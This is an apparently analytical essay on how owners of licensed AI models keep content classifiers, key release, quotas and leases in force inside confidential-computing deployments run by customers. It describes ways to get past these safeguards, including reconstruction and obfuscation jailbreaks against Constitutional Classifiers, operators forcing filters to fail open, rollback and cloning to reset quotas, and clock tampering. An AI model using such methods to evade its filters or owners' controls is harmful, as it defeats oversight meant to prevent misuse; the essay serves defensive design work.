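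The Confidential Containers project, which supplies the key broker in NVIDIA's Kubernetes design, splits the decision to release a key into two steps. A verifier compares evidence with stored reference values and reaches a verdict, and the Rego policy then acts on that verdict. The Rego policy alone doesn't show which software qualifies, because the hashes are stored with the reference values. The configuration template in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* summarises its Rego policy as a check on the processor platform and the GPU. Registering the guest image's hash is a separate task, to be completed before releasing production keys. An owner who wants a filter has to make sure that the final decision also depends on the container that includes it.

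### Filters and the NVIDIA designs

NVIDIA's list of the virtual-machine image's contents ends with "nothing else" and does not include a content filter. The corresponding list for Kubernetes in NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* does not include one either.

NVIDIA deliberately excludes guardrails and built-in authorisation on its *Scope* pages for both virtual machines and Kubernetes. The virtual-machine page also excludes the separation of different customers within one application. The virtual-machine design requires a measured image, confidential computing on the processor and GPU, a verifier, a key management service and logging. None of these is a safeguard, and neither is any of the six items in NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* for Kubernetes. A deployment could therefore comply with either design and answer any question.

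The designs allow a filter, since the owner decides what the image contains. One of NVIDIA's stated aims is to protect the owner's "licensing logic" along with its weights, and that logic could include a usage control. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires any component with access to unencrypted prompts or responses to be inside the attested boundary. A classifier needs to read both, so under this rule it would run next to the model and the measurements would cover it.

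NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides control of the system among several parties, which limits what a filter in the image could do.

| Party | What it controls | Consequence for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Weights, contents of the image, conditions for releasing the key | Can build a filter into the image and withhold the key from any image without it |
| Customer | Approved users, permitted data, where answers go, what to log and keep | Decides who uses the model and whether the owner sees any record of use |
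| Operator | Host machines, network, storage, launch | Can stop the service at any time |
| Application developer | Gateway, handling of prompts, user authorisation | Can change a filter in the gateway without changing the model server's measurements |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, verifier policy, key service | Decides which software receives the key |

The customer mostly manages the usage controls that depend on identity. The hospital decides which users to approve, and its application developer writes the code that checks them, which runs in a gateway in front of the model server. A model owner who wanted to enforce a staff-only rule would have to repeat the check inside the image.

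NVIDIA also does not trust the model owner with access to the customer's operational logs, and it requires audit records of attestation and key release to leave out prompts and responses. The owner can learn when a server in the hospital received the key, but not that someone then asked the model about toxins. To learn that, the owner would need the hospital to agree to share a record of blocked requests. NVIDIA allows customers to make this exception, but many choose to run models on their own machines to avoid sharing such records.

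The two companies may also need to agree on the filter itself. NVIDIA says they can proceed without unrestricted review of each other's source code if they agree on signed software, measured builds, permitted network connections and logging rules. For more sensitive deployments, it suggests source review, an outside audit, or reproducible builds, which let a second party compile the same source and confirm that it produces the same image. A hospital might ask for such checks because a classifier reads everything its staff type.

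Red Hat, the company behind the OpenShift version of Kubernetes, outlines a similar design in *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025). In this work with the open-source project Tinfoil, the model owner packs the weights into an encrypted container image and checks the TEE before releasing the key. The user also checks the TEE before sending any data. Red Hat lists the model and its inference code as the software the user should look for, again without a content filter. It describes the technology as under development and does not promise to support it as a product.

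### Exact hashes and the owner's signature

In the hospital's policy, the owner pinned exact hashes, so only one build of each component qualifies. An owner can instead accept any image that carries their digital signature. Most of the services above support either approach. On AWS, for instance, a condition on `PCR0` pins the image, while a condition on `PCR8` pins the certificate that signed it. Google's service can check for a signature made with a particular key.

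Signatures make updates much easier than pinned hashes do. Suppose an owner has 30 customers, each with a separate key broker, and releases a new classifier every month. Pinned hashes would require 360 policy changes a year, and a site that installs the new image before its policy changes can't get the key. With signatures, the owner signs each new image and all 30 brokers accept it without a policy change.

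But a signature check accepts every image the owner has ever signed with that key. These could include last year's image with a weaker classifier, a test version with no filter, or an image for a government customer whose licence allows things that the hospital's does not. If the hospital's administrator found one of these and started it, the attestation would be valid. A thief with the signing key could also approve a new image with no filter. Pinned hashes avoid these problems as long as the list of hashes is short and correct.

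An owner can reduce the risk by using a separate signing key for each licence and by keeping test versions away from the production key. To block old versions, the owner can put a version number in the signed image and have the policy require a minimum version, say 12. This brings back some of the work, because someone has to raise the minimum at each site whenever the owner retires a version.

NVIDIA's Kubernetes template uses both hashes and signatures. It pins the guest, the small operating system that starts the container, by registering its hash. The owner signs the workload image, which contains the inference server, and the template also has a field for that image's hash. A classifier would most naturally go in the workload image. If the deployed policy checks only that image's signature and not its hash, the hospital can go back to any earlier classifier that the owner signed.

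An owner could also pin the guest image and the inference server but let the server accept a signed classifier file above a minimum version, since the classifier probably needs updating more often as people find new ways to get past it. The rule for accepting a new classifier would be part of the pinned server code, so the administrator couldn't change it without losing the key.

### Who holds the key broker

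So far, someone other than the administrator has controlled the key broker. In NVIDIA's virtual-machine design, however, the owner uploads the keys and the policy to a service on the customer's premises. If the administrator who wants the higher threshold also runs that service, they can register 31aa… as an approved value, and the broker will release the key to the altered software. NVIDIA says its design does not protect against a compromised key-release administrator.

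NVIDIA's design makes the key-release authority a separate role, which by default has no administrative access to the host machines. In the version built with the security company Fortanix, NVIDIA states that the parties name who holds each role in each deployment. To protect the model, its owner controls the policy for the model's key, while the customer controls infrastructure and availability.

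The Kubernetes design is less favourable to the model owner. According to NVIDIA, the security software supplier and the operator register the reference values for the guest, the workload image and the GPU, and control the key broker's configuration. But NVIDIA's table of roles for Kubernetes assigns the approved measurements to the model owner and the reference values to the key-release authority. The configuration template also leaves open whether the broker runs inside the operator's cluster. An owner who adopts this design therefore has to settle by contract who may change the list of approved values, and then check that the installed system matches the contract.

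For the owner, the safest place for the broker is outside the operator's control. The owner could run it or hire a company such as Fortanix, which offers its key service both online and for installation on site. The owner could then refuse the key at the next restart, for example after a breach of the licence. The hospital would give up some independence, because its model could not restart while the network or the key service was down. NVIDIA's design requires the software not to start in that case.

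If the broker must be on site, it helps to keep the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores and uses keys without revealing them. The administrator then cannot simply copy the key. But anyone who controls the module's policy can still approve another image, so the owner has to keep that control or share it, for example by requiring both companies to sign every change.

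The broker can also run inside its own TEE. The owner would verify the broker's attestation before uploading the key, and the broker would accept only policies the owner had signed. It would also need protection against an administrator who restores an older policy from a backup, since the owner's signature on that policy would still be valid.

On a partner cloud, the cloud company often runs both the model's machines and the key service, and may also run the verifier. The model's owner normally writes the key-release policy in its own account, where the cloud's other customers cannot change it. But the owner must still trust the cloud company to prevent the staff who run the machines from altering the key service. An owner who does not accept this can keep the keys with a separate company.

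An air-gapped site needs both the verifier and the broker on the premises. The data for checking the GPU must also be there in advance, and NVIDIA advises operators to store a copy locally. The owner will not see a refusal, or a change to the list of approved hashes, until someone brings the records out.

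## How a content classifier is placed so that every request passes through it

A key broker can ensure that only approved software receives the key to the weights, but once decrypted, the model will answer any text that reaches it. The hospital's toxin filter therefore works only if the owner sets up the approved software so that every prompt to the model and every answer from it must pass through the filter.

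### One request, from the doctor's screen to the answer

When a doctor asks the model how much of a sedative a child can safely take, her computer first sets up an encrypted connection. In many web services, this encryption ends at a load balancer, which distributes traffic across several servers and can read it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an end-to-end alternative in which the program inside the TEE keeps a private key in protected memory and includes the matching public key in its attestation. The doctor's computer checks the attestation and encrypts her question using that public key.

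The attestation has to include the public key because otherwise the doctor's computer might verify a genuine TEE while exchanging keys with an impostor in between. This matters in designs such as the prototype in Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), where the two sides exchange keys before attestation.

The language-model company Cohere sells a service of this kind. According to its *Security Model*, the load balancer carries only encrypted text, although an observer can still see each request's timing, size and destination model. Meta introduced a similar system for WhatsApp's AI features in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025). In Meta's system, the phone also compares the server's measurements with a log kept by another company, currently Cloudflare, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*.

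Once the program has decrypted the question, the owner can place a filter at four points:

1. On the prompt, before the model reads it. This stops an obvious request before the model spends any computation on it.
2. Inside the model. At each layer, a language model produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small formula that scores these numbers for signs of a forbidden subject.
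3. On tool calls. A model that can search records or send email does so by writing a structured request, which the serving software carries out. A filter can check the request first, as the wrapper that Jin and colleagues built around an AI agent does. Whatever the tool returns is new input to the model, so it should go through the prompt filter too.
4. On the answer, as the model writes it. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most chat services send each token as soon as it is ready.

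### Classifiers that read the answer as it appears

A filter that waits for the whole answer makes the doctor wait too. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, trained a classifier that estimates at every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The service can't take back words it has sent, so it ends the stream the first time an estimate crosses the threshold:

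stop at token t if max(p₁, …, pₜ) > threshold

Here p₁ to pₜ are the estimates so far. A second classifier reads the prompt. Both learn from examples that a language model writes to match a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids purifying restricted chemicals.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on nearly all questions in a field. The testers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports, but none of the jailbreaks they reported produced answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the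 prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would make it useless to a hospital.

The improved version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. It stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds excluded from its training, while the model's own refusal training stopped 14%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, and compute use rose by 23.7%. The attacks came from an automated collection, so the 95% figure is weaker evidence than the bounty of how well the system resists determined human attackers.

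Sharma and colleagues also measured what each filter added, using a sample of prompts from the bounty. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model's refusal training alone, 2% with a prompt classifier added, and 0.5% with classifiers on both the prompt and the answer.

### The cascade and the probe

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of attack that got past the older design. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a forbidden question through something harmless, such as the functions of a computer program, and asks the model to reassemble it. In an obfuscation attack, the user has the model give dangerous chemicals innocent names such as "food flavorings", so that the answer looks harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the prompt. These attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%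 on a set of hard science questions, but scored 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks.

Anthropic's researchers replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then reads the answer in small batches alongside it. This took 50% more computation. They made up for this increase with a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little computation screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The first classifier can raise many false alarms, because the exchanges it flags are checked again rather than refused.

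In the final version, a probe does the screening. Its score at token t is

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

where ψₜ is a list of the model's activations at that token, and W and b are numbers learned in training. A single odd token can produce a high score, so the researchers average the scores over 16 tokens during training and use a running average in operation.

Training on whole answers creates another difficulty. Two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph before only one turns to weapons, and ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token by the exponential of its averaged score, so training concentrates on the tokens with the highest averaged scores and gives little weight to the harmless opening.

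The probe is cheap because the model has already computed the activations. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, the researchers estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against 8 billion for running a separate 4-billion-parameter model. In operation, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores:

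final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

| System that Cunningham and colleagues tested | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk attacks found per 1,000 test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

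A high-risk attack gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The attack rates for the four systems are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 such attacks, so chance could explain the order of the last three. The evidence for the reduction in compute is much stronger. If the older design adds roughly the 23.7% that Sharma et al. measured, the newest one adds less than 1%.

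The paper's main comparison is between the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% and the 2025 figure of 0.38%. The researchers' rebuild of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the newer methods account for a small part of that improvement.

Testers found no universal jailbreak against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks against the two-stage cascade, using considerable effort and automated tools.

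A hospital that sends 10,000 requests a day should expect more than the five daily refusals that a 0.05% refusal rate would produce. Sharma and colleagues saw a larger rise in refusals on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own service, where attackers had no copy of the classifier to practise on. A model owner that licenses its weights can also keep the classifier out of attackers' hands by encrypting the classifier's weights along with the model's. The hospital can still inspect the program that runs them.

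### Four places to run the filter

The owner also has to decide where the filter runs in relation to the model server.

| Placement | What the measurements must cover | How the model server refuses other traffic | If the filter crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same process as the model | Server program, classifier or probe weights, settings | Every function that returns an answer calls the filter first | The server usually crashes too, unless its code catches the error and continues |
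| Separate process in the same confidential VM | Both programs, startup order, internal network settings | It listens only on a local connection that the filter alone may open | The server runs on but receives no requests |
| Separate attested VM | Both VMs, and the measurements each accepts from the other | It accepts connections only from a VM that attests as the approved filter | The connection drops |
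| External service | The program that calls the service, plus the service's address and certificate | It sends nothing without a verdict from the service | No verdict arrives, and the measured program decides what to do |

A probe normally belongs in the same process as the model, since it needs the activations as the model computes them. A fault in the probe can then crash the model, and the two compete for the same GPU memory.

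Running the filter and the model server as separate processes isolates their faults while keeping both in one VM. In the simplest version, the filter sits between the doctor and the model. It holds the connection's private key, reads the prompt, passes it to the model, and reads the answer before encrypting it for the doctor. If the model server received the request first and then called the filter, a mistake in the server could skip that call.

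A separate VM suits a large classifier that needs its own GPU, or one filter serving several models. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes a similar design at Meta, an "Output Guard TEE" where a model checks whether message summaries comply with Meta's standards. NCC Group (2025) audited the guard's instructions and a type of connection that combines ordinary web encryption with attestation. The hospital's model server would use such a connection to check that its caller is the approved filter. The list of approved filters has to be inside the measured image, or the administrator could add a filter that approves everything.

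Jin and colleagues used the external option for their content filter. Their wrapper reached Llama Guard 3, an open model from Meta, through a commercial online service. The wrapper's measurement fixes which service it calls, and accepting only one known certificate can stop the operator from substituting a fake service. But the measurement doesn't cover what the service runs, and Jin and colleagues leave each user to decide whether to trust it. The doctor's question also leaves the hospital, and an air-gapped site can't use this placement.

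Many company deployments put the filter outside the model server without attestation. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, for example, places programmable rules between a company's application and the model. The company's own staff configure the model server's network ports and decide where traffic is decrypted. This setup works well for a company that wants to control its own applications, but someone with direct access to the model's port can bypass the rules.

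### When the filter stops answering

Software fails open if it lets requests through when a check is unavailable, and fails closed if it refuses them. A developer running its own service may choose to fail open to keep serving customers during a fault. Failing open is much riskier on a machine that someone else operates, because the operator controls the processor time and the network. The operator could slow the classifier until it timed out, and a server that failed open would then answer every request unchecked. The attestation would remain valid because the operator had changed no measured file.

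The owner therefore needs the measured code to fail closed, so the hospital loses service whenever the filter is down. A filter that works 99.9% of the time would stop the model for almost nine hours a year. Running a second copy of the filter reduces this downtime, as long as the measurements cover both copies.

With a cascade, the owner also has to decide what happens if the second classifier crashes. If the system fails closed, it refuses every request the probe flags, which is 5.5% of traffic on Anthropic's figures. If it fails open, it lets those suspicious requests through. The owner could instead program the system to rely on the probe alone, with a stricter threshold, until the classifier recovers.

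When an answer is streamed, the server must never send more tokens than the classifier has scored. If the classifier fails halfway through, the doctor then gets only the approved half. During Anthropic's first bounty, one tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault in the service, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier raised an alarm. That is around a hundred English words, which could include the important step of a recipe. Attestation can't catch a bug in approved software, but an owner can look for such faults by killing the classifier in the middle of an answer before approving an image.

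### Closing the other ways in

Anyone who obtains the filter's private key can pose as the filter to the doctor or to a model server in another VM. The essay on private AI clouds describes how this could have happened at Meta, where the security company Trail of Bits found that attestation reports contained no fresh number from the client. An attacker who physically extracted the key from one machine could have reused an old report indefinitely. Meta has since fixed this. Generating a new key at each start and requiring a fresh attestation from the filter limits the damage from a stolen key.

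There must also be no way to reach the model without passing through the classifier. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the TEE can communicate only through one predefined tunnel to the host, and they list unnecessary open ports and loose lists of permitted connections among the risks. Model servers often accept requests at several addresses, such as one for chat and another for plain text completion, so a classifier attached only to the chat address would miss requests sent to the other.

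Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that an operator who shows an inspector one compliant VM could run a second, unmonitored VM on the same machine, and calls this a "gaping hole" for a treaty meant to account for all AI computation. The problem is less serious for licensed weights, since the second VM can't decrypt the model unless the key broker also accepts its image.

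Gloria Z thinks such systems may be most likely to fail through gaps in the measurements, such as an unmeasured feature flag or startup argument. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in Meta's system, eight of them severe. One of its lessons concerns environment variables that the measurements left out.

Different classifiers have different settings. Constitutional Classifiers learn their categories in training, so a hash of their weights covers the categories, and only the threshold is a separate setting. Meta's Output Guard is a general language model that follows written instructions, so someone could disable it by editing a sentence in them. NCC Group's audit therefore included the instructions and the proofs Meta publishes for them.

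Attestation shows only which software was loaded, so the owner also needs some assurance that the filter runs. Gloria Z describes how Tinfoil, Red Hat's collaborator, uses a measured startup program to enforce a measured configuration file before anything else runs. In the hospital's case, such a program could keep the model server from starting until the filter had blocked a test prompt.

### What a sealed filter reports to the owner

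A filter inside a TEE can block a request without reporting it, so how much the owner learns about misuse depends on what the hospital agrees to share.

If the filter sends the owner the text of blocked requests, the owner can tell a poisoning plot from a toxicologist's question and use the classifier's mistakes to improve it. But each false alarm sends a harmless question, possibly with a patient's details, to another company. OpenAI has described a plan for its future private service in which automated systems look for misuse and pass only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of reviewers. According to the essay on private AI clouds, such a balance is unlikely to hold, since the provider could later widen the criteria. Attestation helps a little, because if the criteria are in the measured image, widening them changes the measurement, and a customer who checks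 for changes will notice.

Gloria Z suggests sending flagged text to a second sealed system, which would decide what to do under its own privacy rules. The owner would receive only the verdict, not the text. The verdict might include the category, score, time and an account code. The owner could then see that one account had asked about nerve agents on six different days, but not whether its user was a terrorist or the person who writes the hospital's emergency plan. The hospital would have to find out, which would help little if its management were behind the requests.

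A count of blocked requests reveals even less. If the filter normally blocks five requests a day, 60 in one day would be reason to call the hospital. But someone who makes three careful attempts would go unnoticed among the false alarms. Meta limits reports in this way for a WhatsApp scam detector that runs on the phone. It collects usage statistics through confidential VMs whose behaviour outsiders can check.

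If the filter doesn't report blocked requests, the owner relies entirely on blocking and never learns of failed attempts. Finding a jailbreak takes many attempts, and the one high-risk attack against Anthropic's newest system took 30 hours to find. On a monitored service, 30 hours of blocked requests would draw attention long before the attack succeeded, but without reporting, a member of staff could spread them over a month of evenings.

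The hospital also has reason to care how much data the reporting channel can carry, because a channel that can carry text could leak anything the program reads. A fixed message of a few bytes is easier to check. Apple's private cloud passes only eight bits of fraud information when it issues an access token, which allows 256 possible values, although Apple does not disclose what they mean. The reports travel over the hospital's network, which can lose them, so the owner may be unable to tell whether there was nothing to report or the connection failed, unless the software stops working when its reports go unacknowledged.

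## Rate limits and expiry dates on machines the operator controls

A daily quota needs a running total of answers and a clock to tell when the day ends, while a toxin filter can check each question without a record of earlier ones. An expiry date also needs a clock. The hospital's administrator controls the disk that stores the total, chooses when the server restarts, and can start more copies of the program. None of this changes the measurement, because the hospital is still running the approved software.

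### Rollback

Suppose the hospital's licence allows one million tokens a day, and the program saves its total to disk in a form that only it can read or alter. At 8 a.m. the administrator copies the saved file, which records 20,000 tokens. By 3 p.m. the total is 990,000. The administrator stops the server, restores the morning's file and restarts. The program accepts the file because the program itself wrote it, and the hospital has 980,000 more tokens to use. Restoring an older saved state is called a rollback, and an operator who does it r times in a day can use almost r + 1 daily allowances.

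Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025) explain in *TEE Is Not a Healer* that a TEE protects a program's data only while the program runs. Once the power is off, the operator can replace the saved data with an older version without detection. Keeping the usage total only in memory would be no safer, because every restart would reset it to zero.

### Cloning

The operator can also run several copies of the program at once, which is called cloning. Each copy has the approved measurement, so a key broker that checks only measurements gives the key to all of them.

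Briongos and Soriente (2023), in *No Forking Way*, examined 72 applications built on SGX, an Intel TEE that protects part of a program, called an enclave, instead of a whole virtual machine. SGX cannot limit how many identical enclaves an operator starts. Cloning worked against 14 of the applications, including three with defences against rollback. Two copies can load the same saved file while it is still current, so a check for stale data does not detect them.

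If each copy enforces the cap separately, the hospital's real limit is

daily use ≤ k × 1,000,000 tokens

for k copies, up to whatever its hardware can produce. Five copies allow five million. Each copy of a large model needs its own GPU memory, so cloning costs the hospital more hardware, whereas rollback needs only a restart.

The owner can restore the intended total by having the key broker divide one allowance among the copies. With five copies, each receives 200,000 tokens, and a sixth receives nothing. A more flexible broker hands out small shares on request, say 10,000 tokens at a time, until the million is gone. If a copy keeps its share only in memory, a restart forfeits the share and leaves the administrator no file to restore. The hospital then loses at most 1% of its daily allowance each time a copy crashes. The broker must not reissue a lost share, because the copy that reported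 a crash may still be running.

With this arrangement, only the broker's total needs protection against rollback. This helps if the owner runs the broker, but if the hospital runs it, the administrator can try to roll back the broker's disk.

Briongos and Soriente also built a detector that needs no broker. Enclaves that run the same program use patterns in the processor's cache to signal each other, and the operating system cannot easily suppress these signals. The detector slowed programs by at most 4% and scored up to 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed clones with false alarms. It detects only clones on the same machine, so a hospital with two servers could run one copy on each undetected.

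### Counters in hardware

The standard defence against rollback is a monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that software can raise but never lower. Each time the program saves its usage total to a file, it raises the counter and writes the new value into the file. At the next start, it compares the file's value with the counter and rejects an older file because its value is too low.

*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) tested the counters that Intel supplied with SGX. Incrementing a counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds, depending on the processor model, and the memory wore out after about 1.05 million writes. A program that updated its counter every 250 milliseconds would wear out the memory in a few days. A counter updated once per request would last about 105 days at 10,000 requests a day.

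The program can avoid most of these writes by reserving tokens in blocks. It records 10,000 tokens as used, raises the counter once, and then tracks their actual use in memory. At a million tokens a day, this takes 100 updates a day, a rate the same counter could sustain for more than 28 years.

Matetic and colleagues also found that reinstalling Intel's supporting software, or removing the battery that preserves the machine's startup settings, deleted every counter. A program that treated a missing counter as first use would therefore grant a fresh allowance to anyone who did either. *CRISP* (2024) instead uses a small USB device whose storage chip includes a protected counter, and reports that this counter lasts much longer and responds faster than the other off-the-shelf counters it compares.

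A plain counter also has trouble with accidents. If the power fails after the program raises the counter but before it finishes saving the file, every file on the disk has too low a number, and the program will never start again. Parno, Lorch and colleagues, in *Memoir*, designed a way around this for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers. Instead of a counter, their system stores a short summary of every request so far:

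new summary = Hash(old summary, request)

The operator's software writes each request to disk before the protected program handles it. After a crash, the program accepts the saved state only together with the requests that reproduce the stored summary. The operator can make the program repeat a request but cannot substitute a different one, and because the program must be deterministic, the repeat gives the same result. A language model server does not have to be deterministic as a whole, because the owner can put the token count in a small separate module.

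Parno and colleagues ran 1,000 requests through a test module on a desktop computer. Protection against rollback added 76 milliseconds to each request, 43 for writing the request to disk and 33 for updating the TPM. That delay is short compared with the time a language model takes to write a long answer. Wear is a bigger problem, because the TPM's memory should survive only about 100,000 writes, which the hospital would use up in ten days at one write per request. A second version keeps the summary in a TPM register during operation and writes to the lasting memory only twice per startup. It is 17 milliseconds faster but needs a backup power supply, since it can't recover from a sudden power cut. One of Parno and colleagues' modules limited queries to a private database by deducting each from a fixed budget, much as a token allowance would.

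*Rollbaccine* (2025) distinguishes rollback detection, which guarantees only that a program never runs on old data, from rollback resistance, which also lets the program recover and continue. Detection is enough to protect the owner's quota, but the operator also needs recovery. If a hospital restores yesterday's backup after a genuine disk failure, the restore looks the same to the program as cheating, and with detection alone the hospital loses the service. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* proposes allowing rollbacks authorised by a policy. For a licence, the owner could sign an approval for one particular restore, after deducting the tokens the hospital had already used.

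### Counters on other machines

Matetic and colleagues avoided slow hardware counters by having a group of machines store each other's counters. When the hospital's program updates its total, it sends the new counter value to enclaves on the other machines, and after a restart it asks them for the latest value. The group needs

n = f + 2u + 1

machines to tolerate f compromised ones and u that are unreachable. Four machines are enough for one of each. On a local network, an update took only one to two milliseconds longer, with no memory to wear out.

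*Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes a system for analysing private data that also uses a group of TEEs for rollback protection. The paper rejects hardware counters as slow, weakly secure and quick to wear out. It also describes Nimble, another rollback protection system, which keeps a chained record of states in a majority of its TEEs. Nimble can replace TEEs in the group, which a service running for years would need because servers fail.

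These designs suit a licensed model less well than a cloud service. Matetic and colleagues' analysis finds that an attacker can defeat their system only by resetting the whole group to its initial state. That is a strong guarantee when the machines belong to different companies, but a hospital's administrator may control all four. Keshavarzi and colleagues' algorithm can recover even if every machine rolls back at some point, as long as this doesn't happen too often, but a determined administrator can make it happen often. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) relies on a service's users to notice when its history goes backwards. The hospital's staff would benefit from a reset quota, so the model's owner can't count on them to object. At least some of the machines therefore have to belong to the model's owner or to someone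 independent.

### Leases and clocks

A lease limits what an operator can do after the owner withdraws permission. Suppose the hospital's server produces 500 tokens a second and the owner revokes the licence just after renewing the lease. The most the hospital can still generate is

remaining lease time × throughput

assuming that the approved program erases the key and the decrypted weights when the lease ends. If a quota is also in force, the hospital can use no more than the quota has left.

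| Lease | Renewals a day | Most tokens after revocation | The same, if the clock runs 40% slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1 | 43.2 million | 72 million |
| 1 hour | 24 | 1.8 million | 3 million |
| 5 minutes | 288 | 150,000 | 250,000 |

Short leases make the model less reliable for the hospital. With a five-minute lease, any network or key broker failure lasting longer than five minutes stops the model, so the owner has to weigh 150,000 stray tokens against interrupted care.

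The last column matters because the operator may control the clock. *T-Lease* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021) suggests using leases to limit how many enclaves a licence holder runs at once, and implements a lease that resists tampering with time. Its program reads the processor's tick counter, which takes about 30 nanoseconds, compared with 145 to 220 milliseconds for reading a TPM's clock. The operating system can change the tick counter only by interrupting the program, so the program watches for interruptions and renews its lease after each one. To check the counter's speed, it times a series of random-number instructions whose speed the operator can't change.

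Because the time these instructions take varies slightly, an attacker in Trach and colleagues' tests could slow the counter by about 40% or speed it up by 45% with a good chance of escaping notice. The researchers calculated that the party granting the lease should allow for 2.64 times its nominal length, but used a factor of two in their experiments as a compromise. The system added no more than 5% overhead in most configurations. Renewing the lease after every interruption is more burdensome, because an ordinary program in their tests ran for only 15 milliseconds on average between interruptions. Giving the program top priority raised the average to 650 milliseconds.

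Newer hardware reduces the problem. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025) report in *TriHaRd* that Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines, the kind of TEE used in designs for large models, protect the tick counter from the host. On Intel's, changing the counter from the host causes an error. But a tick counter measures only elapsed time, so a program that has just restarted still has to get the date from elsewhere.

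Bettinger and colleagues get the date from a remote time server and have a cluster of enclaves compare clocks between requests. This limits the drift of an honest machine's clock to the usual tolerance of 15 microseconds per second, or about 1.3 seconds a day. The method works while the attacker controls fewer than half the machines, which again assumes that the hospital doesn't run them all. An earlier protocol let one compromised machine push the others' clocks arbitrarily far ahead. That would end a lease early, but it would also reset the daily quota early.

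### A counter on the owner's server, and the Mithril prototype

If the site has a network connection, the owner can keep the total on its own server, where the operator can't restore an old value or split the total among copies. *Fidelius* (2018), a design for protecting web users' secrets from a compromised computer, detects rollback this way. It keeps a revision number on the website's server, sends it to the user's enclave after attestation, and raises it whenever the stored data changes.

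In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, and the French start-up Mithril Security published a prototype that applied the idea to a leased AI model. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a "custodian" who owns a powerful model and a "borrower" who runs it on its own machines. The custodian wants to hide the weights from the borrower, get a trustworthy count of how much the model is used, and keep an off-switch the borrower cannot remove. The institute suggested the United States could one day lease advanced models to allied countries in this way.

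Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes AIGovTool, a prototype in which the borrower starts an SGX enclave that contains no model. The enclave attests to the custodian's server, which then sends it the model over an encrypted channel. The custodian sets a query budget in advance, and the enclave checks the remaining budget with the server before each query. When the budget runs out, the user has to ask for more. The custodian can also switch the model off by shutting down the server, which makes the enclave refuse every further request.

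This is in effect a one-query lease, so revocation leaves the borrower almost nothing to use. The borrower gains nothing from rollback if the custodian's server holds the count. Mithril Security's step-by-step description is less clear about who holds it, because the enclave verifies the budget and contacts the server only for an increase. Even if the enclave holds the count, it starts without a model, so a borrower who restarted it to reset the count would have to attest again, and the custodian could see that.

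The project demonstrated the quota and the off-switch with COVIDNet, a small medical-imaging model, on an ordinary Intel processor. The two organisations published the code but no timings. The institute said the prototype was not necessarily deployable as it stood, because of its speed and because some hardware attacks needed countermeasures. A quota on queries does little to limit a language model, since one query may produce ten tokens or ten thousand. Mithril Security no longer maintains the software underneath the prototype and has moved on to a system that supports GPUs. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes the partners' next joint project, which dealt with proving how a model was trained.

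### Air-gapped sites

An air-gapped site can't use a counter on the owner's server, a remotely renewed lease or an outside time server. It can still use hardware counters and the method of Parno and colleagues, since both work on a single disconnected machine. The site's servers can also hold counters for one another, but one administrator may be able to reset them all.

To deal with cloning, the owner can list the site's processors in the key-release policy and build a fixed share of the token limit for each into the software. Four servers limited to 250,000 tokens a day each will stay within the daily million without communicating with each other. Each server still needs a local counter or a clone detector to stop two copies of the software from each using the server's full share.

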